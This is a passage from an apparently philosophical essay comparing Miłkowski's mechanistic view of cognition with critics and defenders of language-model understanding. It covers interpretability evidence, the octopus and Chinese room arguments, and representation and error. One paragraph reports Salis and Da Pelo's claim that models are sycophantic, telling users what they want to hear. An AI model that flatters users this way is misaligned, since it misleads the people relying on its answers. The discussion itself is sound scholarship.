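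For example, we can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or we can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the question also tests whether the model can talk about grammar. In another case, people had done better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

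A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental network that can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Sometimes one mechanism interferes with another. The clock-arithmetic network had already developed its general method, but memorised answers still interfered with it, so its test scores understated what it had learned.

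Such explanations could become an excuse for any failure. To rule this out, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether performance improves, as Lampinen did. They also have to show that the obstacle is separate from the ability they are testing. Researchers disagree about this separation in puzzles where a model must continue a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took poor results as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, while Taylor Webb and colleagues attributed the results to the need to count positions in the alphabet.

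Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from ours. They think competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible. An unfamiliar method of addition that works for new numbers would count as competence, but a table of memorised sums would not.

Miłkowski can accept most of this. He specifies a capacity before looking for its mechanism, so an unusual mechanism does not show that the capacity is missing. The two sides differ more over hardware. Millière and Rathkopf want to set physical implementation aside when asking what a model can do, because if a competence were defined by its biological material, no computer could have it. Miłkowski insists on physical parts, but he can agree as long as the hardware helps explain the capacity and does not define it. He would need more than general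 competence, though, before calling a system's states representations, since a general method for adding numbers might include no way of detecting its own errors.

### What a proof adds

Very strong performance makes it much less likely that a model copied its answers or guessed them. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software has confirmed proofs step by step. A model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written, and a long proof that passes such a check is not a lucky guess. These results are therefore much better evidence of mathematical competence than a high score on an exam whose questions may have been in the training data.

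We can learn little about how human mathematicians think from proofs found by language models. A system that finds proofs people could not find matches human performance less well in that respect than a weaker system would. Proof-checking software examines only the finished proof, so it would accept the same text whether a system planned the argument or generated a huge number of attempts and kept the one that worked. Either system would have solved the problem, but Miłkowski would want a different explanation for each, and we would need evidence about the process to know which explanation applies.

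### From behaviour to mechanism

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Marcin Rabiza proposes a way to get that evidence. XAI, or explainable AI, is research that aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Rabiza works at Leiden University and the Polish Academy of Sciences, where Miłkowski supervises his research grant. The proposal is Rabiza's own and draws mainly on the work of William Bechtel and other philosophers of mechanism.

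Researchers begin with decomposition, dividing the system into parts and its task into smaller operations. In localisation, they match the operations to the parts that carry them out. In recomposition, which Rabiza treats as optional, they put the pieces together in a model and check whether it reproduces the original behaviour. Single artificial neurons are often the wrong parts to start from, because we can't see what one contributes by looking at it alone. Groups of connected neurons, called circuits, may be more useful.

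Rabiza illustrates this with a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI investigated how an image-recognition network detects curves. They made pictures of what its neurons respond to, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and traced the connections between them. Early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. The team then built a new network from scratch that used the method they had inferred.

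Mistakes are easiest to make in localisation. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern in a network that contributes little to what it does, and may read human concepts into it. So researchers also need to intervene on the pattern, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. Localisation also raises a philosophical difficulty, because Miłkowski's account requires real parts with real causes and effects. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons are abstract descriptions of parts of the physical hardware, and acknowledges that this assumption needs more discussion.

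Even so, interpretability research has begun to produce evidence that behaviour alone can't provide. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2026) draw on this research to argue that language models form internal structures that we can usefully compare to kinds of human understanding, although the models differ profoundly from us.

Researchers could apply the same strategy to the dispute over Centaur. They would search its activations for separate estimates of how often each rocket reaches each planet and what each planet is worth. Then they would alter only the first estimate, as if the rockets had swapped their usual destinations. If Centaur plans, its choice of rocket should change as the formula for Q predicts, while its choice of alien on each planet should stay the same.

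## How does his view compare with those of the "stochastic parrots" critics and the defenders?

Critics of language models hold that the models produce fluent text without understanding it. Defenders reply that the critics rely on bad arguments or overlook what goes on inside the models. Miłkowski published his replies to objections against computationalism in 2017 and 2018, before anyone coined the phrase "stochastic parrot". The Centaur study cites his 2013 book, but no direct exchange between him and the main critics or defenders has turned up. This comparison is therefore a reconstruction from his general theory.

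### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the critics' central argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call anything observable about language its form, for example marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language. They describe it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to get across. A listener understands e by working out i. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

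1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. Communicative intents concern things outside language, so form alone does not contain them.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. Therefore a model that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well. But when a bear attacks and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

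A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice is useful only because the islander knows what the words mean. So their case depends on the claim that nobody can learn a relation from only one of the things it relates. Miłkowski's theory of information counts against a strong version of that claim, as does the Othello network. But he could still accept a weaker version, on which recovering a structure does not determine what the words are about.

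In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the position its name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper concerns practical harms, such as energy use and biased training data. They define a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that the output seems meaningful because readers expect a mind behind any text and read intentions into it.

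That plausibly explains why people find a chatbot's small talk convincing. It works less well for the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, because software can check a proof without attributing intentions to whoever wrote it.

### The Chinese room

Bender and Koller's argument resembles an older one by John Searle. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

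In *Objections to Computationalism* (2018), Miłkowski calls the objection "plausible in some sense" and agrees that meaning does not appear automatically once a machine handles symbols correctly. But he denies that this refutes computationalism, since the brain could be a computer even if something besides computation gives our thoughts their meaning.

He also rejects the charge that computers only manipulate symbols. Computers also control missiles and send documents to printers, and we can break them or set them on fire. But he adds that whether their symbols mean anything is "a completely different matter".

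Another objection is that computers, unlike people, are not organisms. Some philosophers think only a living system, which has to maintain itself, can have states that are correct or incorrect. Miłkowski answers that cognition might require life as well as computation, which would be consistent with computationalism. He also doubts that self-maintenance has much to do with cognition, because a burning candle maintains itself too.

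These replies block the argument that language models only compute and therefore cannot think, but they do not meet the demand for meaning. Miłkowski treats the possibility of genuine artificial intelligence as logically independent of computationalism, so his theory would be unaffected if no language model understood language.

He has become firmer about this independence. In his 2017 paper *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, he wrote that only one objection seemed plausible at first glance, the difficulty of giving machines common sense. A year later he dismissed that one too, because human common sense could result from computation in the brain even if no engineer ever built it into a machine. The common sense that language models now display therefore removes a reason to doubt that brains compute, without showing that they do.

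### Perception, inference and action

Salis and Da Pelo (2026), in *Chatting with LLMs*, agree with Miłkowski that fluent output does not establish cognition. They rely on a premise about design, that even a very simple cognitive system must have perception, inference and action, all connected to an environment. A text-only model by itself has no senses or limbs. They also think it does not draw inferences in a sufficiently integrated way or act on its own initiative, and conclude that it neither thinks nor communicates.

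They see two symptoms of this in the models, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a lack of spontaneity. Salis and Da Pelo blame designs that aim to please users rather than to commit to the truth. They add that a model without access to an environment cannot correct its representations or connect them to things, so its world consists only of its training data.

Miłkowski shares part of this view. In *More Than a Metaphor*, an essay for the Copernicus Festival, he writes that a system can know its environment only if it receives information from it. In *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* (2023), Dodig-Crnkovic and Miłkowski disagree about what computation is, but both accept that cognition requires adaptive information processing that evolution has recruited for control. The mention of evolution probably shouldn't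 be read so strictly that it excludes every machine, because Dodig-Crnkovic allows that machines can have some degree of cognition, and Miłkowski allows elsewhere that artificial systems could have representations.

He would have more trouble with the premise that language models lack a connection to an environment. Salis and Da Pelo limit it to standalone text systems, and many models no longer work that way. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, reads the error message and changes the code. The error message carries information in Miłkowski's minimal sense, just as light on a retina does. Salis and Da Pelo anticipate this objection and argue that new kinds of input are not enough and that the system's structure must allow it to engage with the world. Miłkowski could agree, but he would want to examine the agent before deciding whether its structure does.

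The two symptoms are weak evidence. Human flatterers have minds, and flattering someone well may require a good grasp of what that person believes. A system that waits for a prompt might still think once it receives one.

### Naming what is missing

Hussain and colleagues criticise a simpler way of dismissing the models, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "justaism". One version is that a model is just a next-token predictor. They respond with a parody, that humans are "just next-child producers" because evolution shaped us to reproduce. Their point is that a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Millière and Buckner call this kind of dismissal the redescription fallacy.

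In the other version, a model is just a machine, and only humans can have cognition. Hussain and colleagues point out that biologists learned a great deal once they stopped assuming that only humans have emotion and self-awareness and looked for them in animals. They ask critics to say exactly which capacity the models lack, and to hold humans to the same standard.

In his surveys, Miłkowski had already examined arguments of this kind, which hold that people ψ, computers will never ψ, and artificial intelligence is therefore impossible, where ψ stands for any ability. Sceptics once used winning at chess as ψ. Other choices, such as having a proper name or using exactly as much energy as a human, are irrelevant. He thinks the argument works only if ψ is a capacity for processing information that people have and computers lack. His work with Bielecka supplies a candidate, the ability to detect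 one's own errors in representing. So he can name a specific capacity without claiming that language models lack it.

Miłkowski disagrees with Hussain and colleagues about evidence. They want discussions of cognition to focus on what we can observe and to use clear benchmarks, because a system affects the world mainly through its behaviour. Miłkowski thinks behaviour shows which capacity needs explaining, but often doesn't show which mechanism produces it.

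Their rebuttal is also narrower than its title suggests. They explicitly exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, whose arguments they regard as conceptual progress, and they offer no positive case that language models have cognition. Their paper therefore does not refute the argument from form.

### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, do offer a positive case that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They begin with ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another: to answer the question, ChatGPT must believe something about France, and to have a reason to answer, it must want something.

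Critics usually point to something the models lack, such as a body or a connection between words and things. Cappelen and Dever call this a "game of lacks". A defender can reply that the model does have the missing thing, or that understanding does not require it. The defender can also argue that, since ChatGPT plainly understands questions, one of the critic's premises must be false. Cappelen and Dever advise readers to ignore the octopus and Chinese room thought experiments, and deny that there is a symbol grounding problem.

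Miłkowski would agree with the defenders that calling a model "just" a text predictor proves nothing. As they point out, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. They also reply to critics who say that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Such a critic either counts understanding questions as something the model does, and so admits that it understands, or leaves understanding out, and so assumes without argument that the model doesn't understand. Miłkowski's account suggests a simpler answer, that "it predicts text" describes a task and not a mechanism, so it does not yet explain how the model does anything.

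He would disagree with their starting point. In the Copernicus Festival essay, he imagines that Faust receives a computer called Mephistopheles 2.0, whose function is always to deny. It prints "NO" whether Faust types "YES" or "NO". The rule "print NO" predicts everything the machine does, though somebody watching might say that it disagrees with Faust. We have far better reasons to say that ChatGPT understands a question than to say that this machine disagrees, but both descriptions go beyond the output and might be wrong.

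Inferring a whole mind from one capacity is also risky, because a capacity can exist without the others that normally accompany it. People with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke, speak fluently but have difficulty understanding words. A mechanist would therefore want separate evidence for belief, desire and understanding.

Cappelen and Dever have a good reply available to anyone who demands a mechanism before granting understanding. People knew that their neighbours understood questions long before they knew anything about neurons. Miłkowski can accept this, since he also identifies a capacity before he looks for what produces it. But our neighbours have bodies, brains and childhoods much like our own, which gives us reason to think that similar processes produce their answers. We have no such reason with a system that learned from a vast record of other people's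 answers, so its answers are weaker evidence. Cappelen and Dever differ most from Miłkowski in denying that interpretability research can help us discover a model's mental states.

### Looking for understanding inside

Beckmann and Queloz's approach is much closer to Miłkowski's. They hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by the internal organisation each needs. A model has conceptual understanding if a single internal state unites different descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links such states to represent facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact method that covers them all, as the clock-arithmetic network did.

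Their main example of a concept comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found an activation pattern in the model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names the bridge, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. The pattern is strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

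This experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model says. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that the system succeed because the pattern resembles its target. A single pattern that switches on for a single bridge looks more like a detector. Any structural resemblance would have to lie in the relations among many such patterns, for example if the patterns for nearby bridges were arranged as the bridges are. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also argues that representations partly drive the models' behaviour. According to Beckmann and Queloz, he requires that a model use an internal state in a way that explains the model's success, which is close to Miłkowski's condition.

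The clearest disagreement is about error. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects organs. A state can thereby acquire the function of representing the bridge, and it is in error if it switches on for something else. Miłkowski is sympathetic to such theories, and he says in his 2018 survey that some of them can solve the grounding problem. But such an error may be detectable only by an observer who knows the state's history, and Bielecka and Miłkowski want the system itself to be able to detect it.

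Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, leave out the same requirement. They test language models against five conditions from theories of representation: carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising through selection. They conclude that the models meet all five, although they find the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. A system could meet these conditions without being able to notice its own mistakes.

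Critics also have a good reply to evidence of internal structure, and Beckmann and Queloz state it themselves. Any system that predicts text efficiently will develop internal states that correlate with whatever produced the text. So we should expect a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge even if the model has learned only how people write about the bridge. The same doubt applies to the pattern's function, since training may have selected it because it helps predict sentences about the bridge, not because it represents the bridge. The pattern also responds to pictures, which makes this less likely, though pictures can be training data too.

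An experiment could test whether a model responds to the bridge itself or only to what people have written about it. Suppose workers repainted the bridge green, and a model with a camera had read only descriptions of it as orange. If the model detected the conflict, checked whether the light or the camera was at fault, and then changed its description, it would be using the bridge to correct its text. Researchers would also have to show that the bridge pattern contributed to the correction.
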